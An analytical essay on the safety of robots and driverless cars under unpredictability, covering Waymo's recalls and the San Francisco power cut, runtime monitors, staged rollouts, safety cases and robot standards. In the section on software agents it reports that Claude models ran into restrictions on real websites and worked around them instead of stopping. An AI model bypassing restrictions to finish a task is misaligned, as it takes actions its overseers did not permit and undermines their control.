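4. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government, whoever was at fault.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 8 in its centre. If they drive 80 per cent of their miles in the suburbs, their average is 3.2. But if Waymo drives half its miles in the centre, the right comparison is 5, the average for human drivers who do the same.

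Comparing raw crash counts would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even the lightest contact. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of its reported crashes changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mile per hour.

Outside researchers disagree about how much the comparison proves. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes in its announcement, finds the consistency across cities persuasive. Koopman's point about the age of ordinary cars and IIHS's finding of smaller, less even reductions are reasons for more caution.

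If new cars have 30 per cent fewer injury crashes than average cars, and the correction for unreported crashes should not be applied, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 1.79 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 63 per cent lower. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but only a very large error in the human rate would remove it.

The percentages for single cities are less reliable. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco is therefore largely due to the high human rate there.

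Besides freeway crashes, the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a Waymo stops in a bad place and two other cars collide while steering round it, the figures don't include that crash. They also don't include traffic violations in which the Waymo hits nothing.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.

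In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. It had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

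The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December the company filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions. However, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a case in Austin where a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

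Waymo believed that the software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin school district disagreed. By late November the district had documented 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes its complaint that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Those five are weaker evidence against the update than later violations, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The latest was on 12 January, when every car had the update.

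The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. The regulator, NHTSA, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was still asking for this in January.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, but that doesn't show the fix was ineffective, because the fault had been on the road for only two months before it, and almost twelve months passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the count covers that whole period, and we ignore school holidays and the growth of the fleet, about 64 per cent of incidents would have come after the fix even if it had cut the weekly number by 70 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted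 Came After the...* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate the real reduction, because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

Encountering a school bus on an American street is a known situation, but a software update made the cars handle it worse, and the fix did not end the violations.

### Floods and roadworks

In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall about flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross could slow down without stopping. Because the software had recognised the danger, this was a known situation that the cars handled poorly.

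The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. The trade outlet CBT News reports eight on 19 April, but the filing is the better source. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures.

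Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

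Roadworks are an ordinary part of driving, and signs and cones exist to make them obvious. In April the cars missed signs, and in May they drove between cones set out in a line. An engineer who had studied only the Phoenix cases might not have anticipated the May failures. But the hazard in both months was roadworks, and by May the company knew that its cars sometimes failed to avoid them.

### Closed lanes after another update

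Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) both take this sequence from the recall documents.

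Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates what appears to be the event in the last three entries to 5 November, a day before the update. If that were right, we couldn't use those entries to judge whether the update worked. The date in the recall documents is probably more reliable, since Waymo has the cars' records.

The entries took place on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also reports Waymo's reply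 that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole driverless fleet. The figure of 3,871 in a press report mentioned by The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* comes from the June recall. One of the new recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a software fix, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

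The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

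It is hard to tell how much the June remedy helped on freeways. The spring recall lists 13 entries into construction zones in 38 days, and the autumn recall lists 11 entries into closed lanes in 40 days. We can't compare the rates without the freeway mileage for each period, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and the fleet had grown by the autumn. The remedy clearly didn't solve the problem, but there is no sign that it made the problem worse.

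### A robot that followed its program

The Waymo cars went wrong while responding to their surroundings. A robot that does not respond to its surroundings can be dangerous too.

In June 2026 a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot from a Chinese manufacturer, kicked a child while performing a programmed routine. The robot did what its programmers had specified, but a child unexpectedly came close enough to be kicked.

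An engineer could have predicted the robot's intended movements, perhaps to within a few centimetres, because they came from a fixed script, yet the kick was still adverse behaviour. Premise 2 of the argument, that a robot's behaviour depends partly on the people around it, did not apply to the leg's movement. That was part of the problem, because a robot that stopped when somebody approached would have been much safer, though less predictable from its script.

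Performing robots attract children, so the organisers of any such show should expect one to come too close, even if nobody can know which child or when. A barrier a couple of metres from the robot would probably have been enough.

### Software agents on the open web

The web is also an open environment, since nobody can list every page and form that a software agent might encounter. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

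This resembles the school bus fault in that the Waymo software gave clearing the road priority over staying stopped, and Claude gave finishing its task priority over respecting a restriction. The construction zone recall also mentions wrong priorities, between a closed lane and other hazards. Designers can list the goals and test what happens when each pair conflicts. With 20 goals there are only 190 pairs, although each pair can conflict in more situations than designers can list.

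A web agent can take more kinds of action than a car, which can only steer, accelerate, brake and do a few minor things such as signal. The agent can send messages, submit forms and change records, and each website gives it new things to do. A speed limit caps the energy of every collision, but there is no similar numerical limit on the harm a submitted form can do, so engineers have to limit which sites the agent can visit and which actions it can take.

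Anthropic and Waymo both ended up withdrawing their systems from parts of the world where they couldn't be confident the systems would behave properly. This works even if nobody understands the cause of the failure yet, but it gives up whatever the systems were useful for there.

### Unforeseeable, or merely not prevented?

A failure is *unforeseeable* if nobody could reasonably have listed that kind of situation beforehand. It is merely *unprevented* if people knew about the kind of situation and could have taken a practical measure against it, but didn't, or took one that was too weak. By this standard most of the failures were merely unprevented:

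| Failure | Was the kind of situation known? | Role of software changes | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Yes | An update caused it, and a fix did not end it | Testing each release with staged school buses |
| Flooded lanes | Yes, and the cars detected the water | None known | Stopping, or avoiding fast roads in heavy rain |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Yes | None known | Better maps of closures, or staying off freeways |
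| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Yes, from the spring at the latest | Updates were not enough | Staying off freeways until tests showed that the remedy worked |
| Officer hidden from view | Only partly | None known | Waiting until the officer is visible again, if waiting is safe |
| Unitree G1 | Yes | None | A barrier |
| Claude on real websites | Yes in general, but not in each particular form | None known | Limits on which sites and actions the agent can reach |

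Almost any accident looks foreseeable in hindsight, so evidence from before the accident is more convincing. For some of these failures, that evidence is strong. School buses had their own traffic laws long before Waymo existed, and Waymo had recalled its cars over construction zones before they entered closed lanes in October.

A better objection is that the classification depends on how much detail we use to describe a situation. "A stopped school bus" was on everybody's list, but "a stopped school bus that a new prediction method classifies as about to move" was probably on nobody's. We can make any failure unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail, or foreseeable by describing it vaguely enough ("something in the road"). As with the types of encounter in the delivery robot's log, we should count two situations as different only if the robot needs to act differently in them. A robot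 beside a school bus with flashing lights should stay put, whatever its software predicts, so the situation was foreseeable at the level of detail that mattered, even though the cause of the failure was not.

Testing each release with staged school buses would have been sensible but might not have caught the fault. By the 3/n rule, 300 encounters would probably have revealed a failure rate of one in 100. Detecting a rate of one in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 encounters, which is practical only in simulation.

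The collision with the hidden officer is the best example of an unavoidable surprise among these cases, though an imperfect one. Engineers know that people disappear behind vehicles and that police officers direct traffic, but they may never have considered the two together. There are far too many such combinations to test them all, and some will be harmful. A cautious default, such as not proceeding on an instruction once its source is out of sight, could cover many of them without anyone listing them, but it could also leave the car stopped in the middle of a junction.

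These cases are also a biased sample. They became public because a regulator, a school district, a company or a bystander with a camera noticed something wrong. If a Waymo meets something nobody has thought of and drives round it, there is usually no report. We therefore can't estimate from these cases what share of new situations the cars handle badly, and many of the cases that have embarrassed the company involved familiar situations.

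In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, which led to two federal investigations. Few things in traffic are more predictable than children sometimes being in the road near a school, and a company can decide in advance how fast its cars should drive there.

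## How can harm be limited when it cannot be foreseen?

Many safety measures, like a speed limit near a school, work without anybody knowing who will get in the way, or when. Each relies on a fact that is easier to find out than future behaviour, such as how much the robot weighs or whether anybody is nearby. The measure fails if the designers get that fact wrong.

### Limits on mass, speed and force

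A limit on impacts requires little more than physics. Suppose the delivery robot has a springy bumper and runs into somebody who is standing against a wall. If the bumper absorbs all the robot's kinetic energy, then ½mv² = ½kx², where m is the robot's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the bumper and x the distance it compresses. The greatest force is kx, which works out as

F = v√(mk)

A 35-kilogram robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour, with a bumper stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, hits with a force of about 700 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. The designers can halve this force by halving the speed. Otherwise, they would have to make the robot four times lighter or the bumper four times softer, and the softer bumper would compress by 28 centimetres instead of 14.

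Limiting robots' speed is therefore attractive. China's new national standards for humanoid robots recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报.

A limit on walking speed doesn't limit the energy of a fall. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of about 9 joules. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 550 joules, more than 60 times as much. Even a gentle push can cause a serious injury if the robot is holding a knife.

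### Keeping robots and people apart

To keep people away from a robot, engineers need to know where people are, but not what they intend to do. Factories have traditionally used fences. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* lists safety scanners and light curtains as alternatives. A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. If people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and a robot arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 80 centimetres beyond the arm's reach.

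Somebody running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres in that half second, so the curtain would be too close. A curtain also can't protect a technician who is already inside when a colleague restarts the machine. The delivery company can't put up a fence or a curtain on a pavement, but it can send its robots out when few people are about.

A restricted operating domain requires the company to know which conditions its robot can handle and to notice when they no longer hold. The delivery company might allow its robots only on dry pavements in one district, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways. But conditions can change while a robot is out. Suppose a robot is 2 kilometres from its depot when the company gets 15 minutes' warning of rain. Getting back takes 20 minutes, so the robot spends the last five on wet pavement. To prevent this, the company has to keep its robots within 1.5 kilometres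 of shelter.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A learned controller may be too complicated to verify, but engineers can add a *runtime monitor*. This much simpler program, like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, checks each command before the robot carries it out. If a command fails the check, a backup controller takes over, which may do nothing except brake.

The monitor has to work out whether the backup could still stop the robot in time if the robot obeyed the proposed command until the next check. For an obstacle that isn't moving, it could if the clear distance ahead is greater than

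vτ + v²/(2b)

where v is the top speed, τ the time between checks and b the braking rate. With ten checks a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot with a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour needs 86 centimetres. If it has less, the backup brakes, whatever the learned controller wanted to do and for whatever reason. The engineers have to verify the monitor, its sensors and the brakes, but they can leave the learned controller unverified.

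This protection is weaker if both programs miss the same people. Suppose the learned controller and the monitor each miss one person in 1,000. If these errors are independent, both miss one person in a million. But if both programs use the same camera, people who are hard for one to detect are probably hard for the other. If the monitor misses one in ten of the people whom the controller misses, both miss one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The monitor should therefore use a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner.

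False alarms are a problem too. At ten checks a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm once per 10,000 checks makes the robot brake for no reason almost four times an hour. The company may then be tempted to relax the limits.

A monitor also checks only what its designers thought to measure. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Robey says that shutting robots down at preset limits was often enough when people could anticipate most risks, but that robots with AI need several layers of protection. A household robot that follows spoken instructions could hand a toddler a bottle of bleach without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance.

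### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these measures end with the robot stopping, so its designers need to know a state in which it can wait safely. A box-shaped robot on wheels is usually safe standing still, but a humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall.

A robot can limit the harm from a fall by lowering itself beforehand. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when somebody comes round the corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Kneeling leaves it less far to fall, but would be a poor choice on a staircase.

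A driverless car that stops in traffic can cause an accident. Suppose it stops in its lane just after a bend, where drivers travelling at 100 kilometres an hour cannot see it until they are 80 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop, and so will hit the car at about 64 kilometres an hour.

Designers can give a self-driving car several fallbacks, such as leaving at the next exit, pulling onto the hard shoulder, and stopping in its lane only as a last resort. But the better fallbacks need more of the car to be working. To pull over, the car has to steer and detect the hard shoulder, but it may be stopping because its cameras have failed.

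### Human help and old software

Human intervention only works if somebody notices the problem in time. If a remote operator takes two seconds to react to a video, a robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour travels another 3.3 metres, so the operator will be too late to prevent many collisions. People are much more useful in strange situations that develop slowly. For example, an operator who sees a wheelchair user waiting in the road can tell the robot to back away from the kerb, though it might be quicker if the wheelchair user could press a "please move" button on the robot.

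Most uses of humanoid robots are still specialised and often require a human to operate the robot remotely, according to a statement by the International Federation of Robotics in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

A correlated failure can overwhelm operators. Five people may easily look after 100 delivery robots that rarely need help. If a faulty update stops all 100 at once and each rescue takes three minutes, the last robots wait almost an hour, and some may be blocking kerbs.

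The company can also roll back a faulty update, which means returning to the previous version of the software. It needs evidence that the robots got worse after the update, but it doesn't need to know why. A rollback might have reduced Waymo's school bus violations before anybody found the cause, if somebody had connected the violations with the update.

A rollback also brings back every fault that the update had repaired, and it doesn't remove a fault that was there from the beginning. The old software may not run properly with newer maps or sensors, so the company should test the rollback before it needs to use it.

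### Releasing a fleet in stages

If a robot has a defect that nobody knows about, the company can at least limit how many people the defect hurts before somebody discovers it. Suppose a hidden defect causes one accident per 10,000 robot-days on average, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. If N robots work for t days, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − e^(−Nt/10,000)

For 100 days of work, this gives:

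| Robots | Robot-days | Chance that the defect shows itself | Expected accidents if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The defect will probably not show up in a small trial but almost certainly will in a large release, where it will cause about ten accidents if nobody reacts.

Now suppose the company does react, and withdraws its robots D days after the first accident. If they would otherwise have kept working, the expected number of accidents is

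1 + ND/10,000

With 1,000 robots and a delay of 30 days, that is four accidents. Suppose the company instead releases 10 robots for 100 days, then 100 robots for another 100 days, and then all 1,000, pausing between stages until every report has arrived. The defect has a 10 per cent chance of first appearing in the first stage, a 57 per cent chance of first appearing in the second, and a 33 per cent chance of appearing only after the full release. The expected number of accidents falls from four to about 2.2.

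Faster reporting would help even more. If the company needed only one day to withdraw its robots, it could expect 1.1 accidents after releasing all 1,000 at once and 1.04 after releasing them in stages. If it could react instantly, there would be one accident either way, because the company learns about this kind of defect from the first accident. Staging reduces only the later accidents that happen before the company knows about the first one.

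A company can limit harm further if it also learns from near misses. If there are 19 near misses for every accident, the first sign of the defect will be harmless 95 per cent of the time. But if only one accident in four is reported to the company, and near misses never are, four accidents will happen on average by the time it receives its first report.

Staging is more valuable when many robots meet the same trigger at once. Suppose the defect makes one robot in 100 cause an accident on the first icy morning. A fleet of 1,000 would have about ten accidents before anyone could respond, while a fleet of 100 would have about one. But a trial from May to August would not reveal the defect, so the small fleet has to operate in winter. The stages in this example also delay full deployment by 200 days, and if the robots are safer than the vans they replace, more people will be hurt during that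 time.

### Safety cases and the assumptions in them

Before each stage, somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies the next one. Many safety engineers organise this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The delivery company might set out its tests with the dummy child like this:

- Claim: the robots hit a running child less than once per 10 million kilometres.
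- Argument: a child runs in front of a robot once per 10,000 kilometres, and the robot fails to stop less than once per 1,000 such encounters.
- Evidence: observations on the street, and 3,000 tests with a dummy in which the robot always stopped.
- Assumption: real children run out in much the same way as the dummy.

Testing the claim directly would take decades, but the company can check parts of the argument much sooner. Its 50 test robots together cover 2,000 kilometres a day, so in 50 days they should meet about ten running children. If they meet 17 or more, the company should investigate, because that would happen less than 3 per cent of the time if the argument's rate were correct. Engineers call such a measurement a safety performance indicator, and it can reveal a mistake in the safety case before anybody gets hurt.

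Indicators cover only assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the delivery company took it for granted that a stationary robot is harmless, no indicator will count blocked kerbs. The company also wants its argument to succeed, which is a good reason to have an outsider look for gaps in it.

Incident reports can expose some of these gaps if the wheelchair user can find out whom to tell and which robot was involved. The news article *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026) describes a new standard in China under which every humanoid keeps one unchangeable identity number from the factory to the scrapyard. This number makes it easier to connect an accident with a particular machine's history.

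Companies would learn faster if they shared their reports. Suppose five companies each run 20 robots with the same faulty part, which causes an average of one accident per 10,000 robot-days. In 100 days, each company has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing an accident among its own robots, but a 63 per cent chance of learning about at least one if all five share their reports.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

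Some risk will remain even with all these measures. The rules for deciding whether to accept it can give different answers. Suppose vans make a million deliveries a year in a city and injure ten people, two of them pedestrians. A company wants to replace the vans with robots that would injure six people a year, all of them pedestrians.

Whether a robot meets the rule that it should be *no worse than a competent human* depends on which human we compare it with. The robots are safer than van drivers, who injure ten people per million deliveries, but more dangerous than couriers on foot if couriers injure only one. The rule can also apply to particular conduct instead of averages. For example, neither a human driver nor a driverless car should pass a stopped school bus, even with an excellent safety record.

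The robots achieve a *net reduction in harm* because they injure six people a year instead of the vans' ten. But they injure three times as many pedestrians as the vans did, and those pedestrians may not be the people who benefit from cheaper groceries. If lower prices led people to order twice as often, the robots would injure 12 people a year, more than the vans did, although each delivery would still be safer.

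British safety law uses a different rule, which requires a company to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. The company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose softer bumpers cost £100,000 and would prevent two injuries, which the regulator values at £80,000 each. The company has to fit them, even if its robots are already safer than vans. It probably doesn't have to buy a £5 million sensor that would prevent one more injury. However, the rule doesn't determine whether the remaining injuries are acceptable, and it would allow a very dangerous robot if nobody could afford to improve it.

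Combining the rules is probably best. A regulator could require at least a net reduction in harm, plus every reasonably practicable improvement beyond that, and compare robots with competent people where rules for human conduct already exist.

### New technology as an experiment on society

All these calculations need an estimate of the harm, and there may be no good estimate for a new kind of robot. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) therefore treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society, and adapts the ethical principles for experiments on people to it.

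The framework has 16 conditions, several of which resemble good engineering practice. The people in charge should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests. They should then monitor the technology, expand its use gradually and be willing to stop. It must also be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, but van de Poel doesn't require proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody has the knowledge to show that yet.

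Consent is harder to arrange than in a drug trial, where each participant can refuse to take part. The delivery robots affect everybody who uses the pavement, including people who will first visit the town tomorrow. Even if we could ask them all, requiring everybody's consent would give each person a veto. If each of 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they would all agree would be about one in 22,000. Their consent also could not be fully informed, because some risks are still unknown.

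Instead of individual consent, the framework requires that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those affected be able to influence it and withdraw from it. It also calls for extra protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of risks and benefits, because a majority might otherwise impose the risks on a minority.

Letting people withdraw would be the hardest condition to meet with delivery robots. Residents can stop ordering from them, but might still meet one whenever they use the pavement. Keeping robots off some streets, or off all streets at certain hours, would partly make up for this.

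Under the framework, harm should also be reversible, or compensated where it isn't, and society should avoid becoming dependent on the technology. Avoiding dependence addresses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it may be too well established to change. If the town's shops sell their vans and dismiss their drivers, the council can no longer stop the robots without stopping deliveries. Keeping a few vans would let some deliveries continue if the council stopped the robots.

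van de Poel regards the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and not as a checklist. That seems right for technologies as different as sunscreen and nuclear power, but it gives a regulator little help when two conditions conflict.

### Safety standards for service robots and humanoids in 2026

Industrial robots have the most developed standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for them, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new version includes safety requirements for robots that work with people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a further US standard on the duties of companies that use mobile robots in their factories.

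ISO 13482 is the most important standard for robots in homes and public places. The ISO (2014) edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. In June 2026 a replacement was in the final stage of approval. ISO describes it as covering service robots for personal and commercial use, and it takes into account the conditions of physical contact between people and robots.

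The replacement may not be strict enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the replacement sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The objection about tests is only partly fair, because ISO has a separate document with test methods for these robots. However, each manufacturer chooses its tests based on its own risk assessment, so a hazard it overlooks may never be tested.

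Humanoids fit badly into this system. IEEE (2025), an international association of engineers, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The British standards body BSI points to a gap in the standards for factories: the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry.

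A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill that gap, but in June 2026 it was still a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028. ISO intends it only for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. The draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for the same humanoid in a kitchen. ISO is also writing joint safety requirements for industrial and service robots, but these were only a working draft in April 2026.

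China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids will take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 新浪科技's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers testing in simulation. Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) calls them "recommended" standards.

Apart from the speed limit near people, the requirements that 北京日报 describes mostly concern ability. For example, a robot should update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and should succeed in at least 85 per cent of its attempts to grasp soft or fragile objects. A robot could therefore fail to grasp three wine glasses in twenty and still meet the standard. An expert who helped to draft the standards describes such figures as minimum requirements.

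China plans more standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write them by 2028, including some on safety governance.

Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots. The robotics federation names safety standards as one of the obstacles to wider use. But China is already preparing to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000, so many thousands will probably be in use before the ISO standard for balancing robots is published.

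## When is unpredictability a reason not to deploy?

People use many machines that they can't fully predict, and correct the faults as they appear. This works for robots too, as long as the failures are small, visible and reversible. If a delivery robot tips over and breaks a dozen eggs, the customer complains, the company sends more eggs, and an engineer moves the battery lower.

A faulty update that stops every robot in a town may do too much damage before anybody can learn from it. People also can't learn from a failure they don't notice. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) describes how the GPS antenna of the passenger ship Royal Majesty came out of position in 1995, about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The equipment kept showing positions, but they were wrong, and the ship sailed for thirty hours without the crew noticing that it was off course, until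 it ran onto a sandbar.

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo or compensate for. A death is irreversible for the victim, but engineers can still learn from it how to protect other people. The worst case is a catastrophe from which society can't recover, because then it is too late for anyone to benefit from what was learned.

### A thousand robots

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each fails on one day in 1,000. On average one robot fails per day, whether the failures are independent or all come from a shared trigger. If they are independent, the chance of exactly k failures on one day is

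P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k robots out of 1,000. Adding up the chances for k = 10 and above gives about one in ten million. With a shared trigger, all 1,000 robots fail together about one day in 1,000.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Ten or more failures on one day | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in about 2.7 years |
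| Chance that a 100-day trial shows no failures | Practically zero | 90% |

The last row is the most worrying because, with a shared trigger, the company would probably have seen no failures after 100 days. With independent failures, it would have seen about 100 by then and could estimate the rate quite well.

Real fleets probably have both kinds of failure. If 95 per cent of failures are independent and 5 per cent come from the shared trigger, the whole fleet fails about once every 55 years, which means a one in six chance in any ten years. The fleet still averages one failure per day, but a crew that easily copes with one stopped robot can't quickly collect 1,000.

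### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car occasionally asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

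A queue like this can grow quickly even when the cars' software works as its designers intended. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 30 requests arrive per minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a car has to wait 15 minutes for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a timeline. The first traffic lights went dark around noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to fetch it. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the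 effect of the dark traffic lights.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of a power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold, when the power cut had already raised the number of emergency calls by about 40 per cent.

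Most of the stops were reversible, but a 40-minute delay can do irreversible harm to someone who needs an ambulance. The failure was also only partly visible to the public. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars. It published the figures three weeks later, but at a hearing in March it still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

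There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. Judging by that record, there was good reason to trust them.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company whose software and remote workers deal with each car separately.

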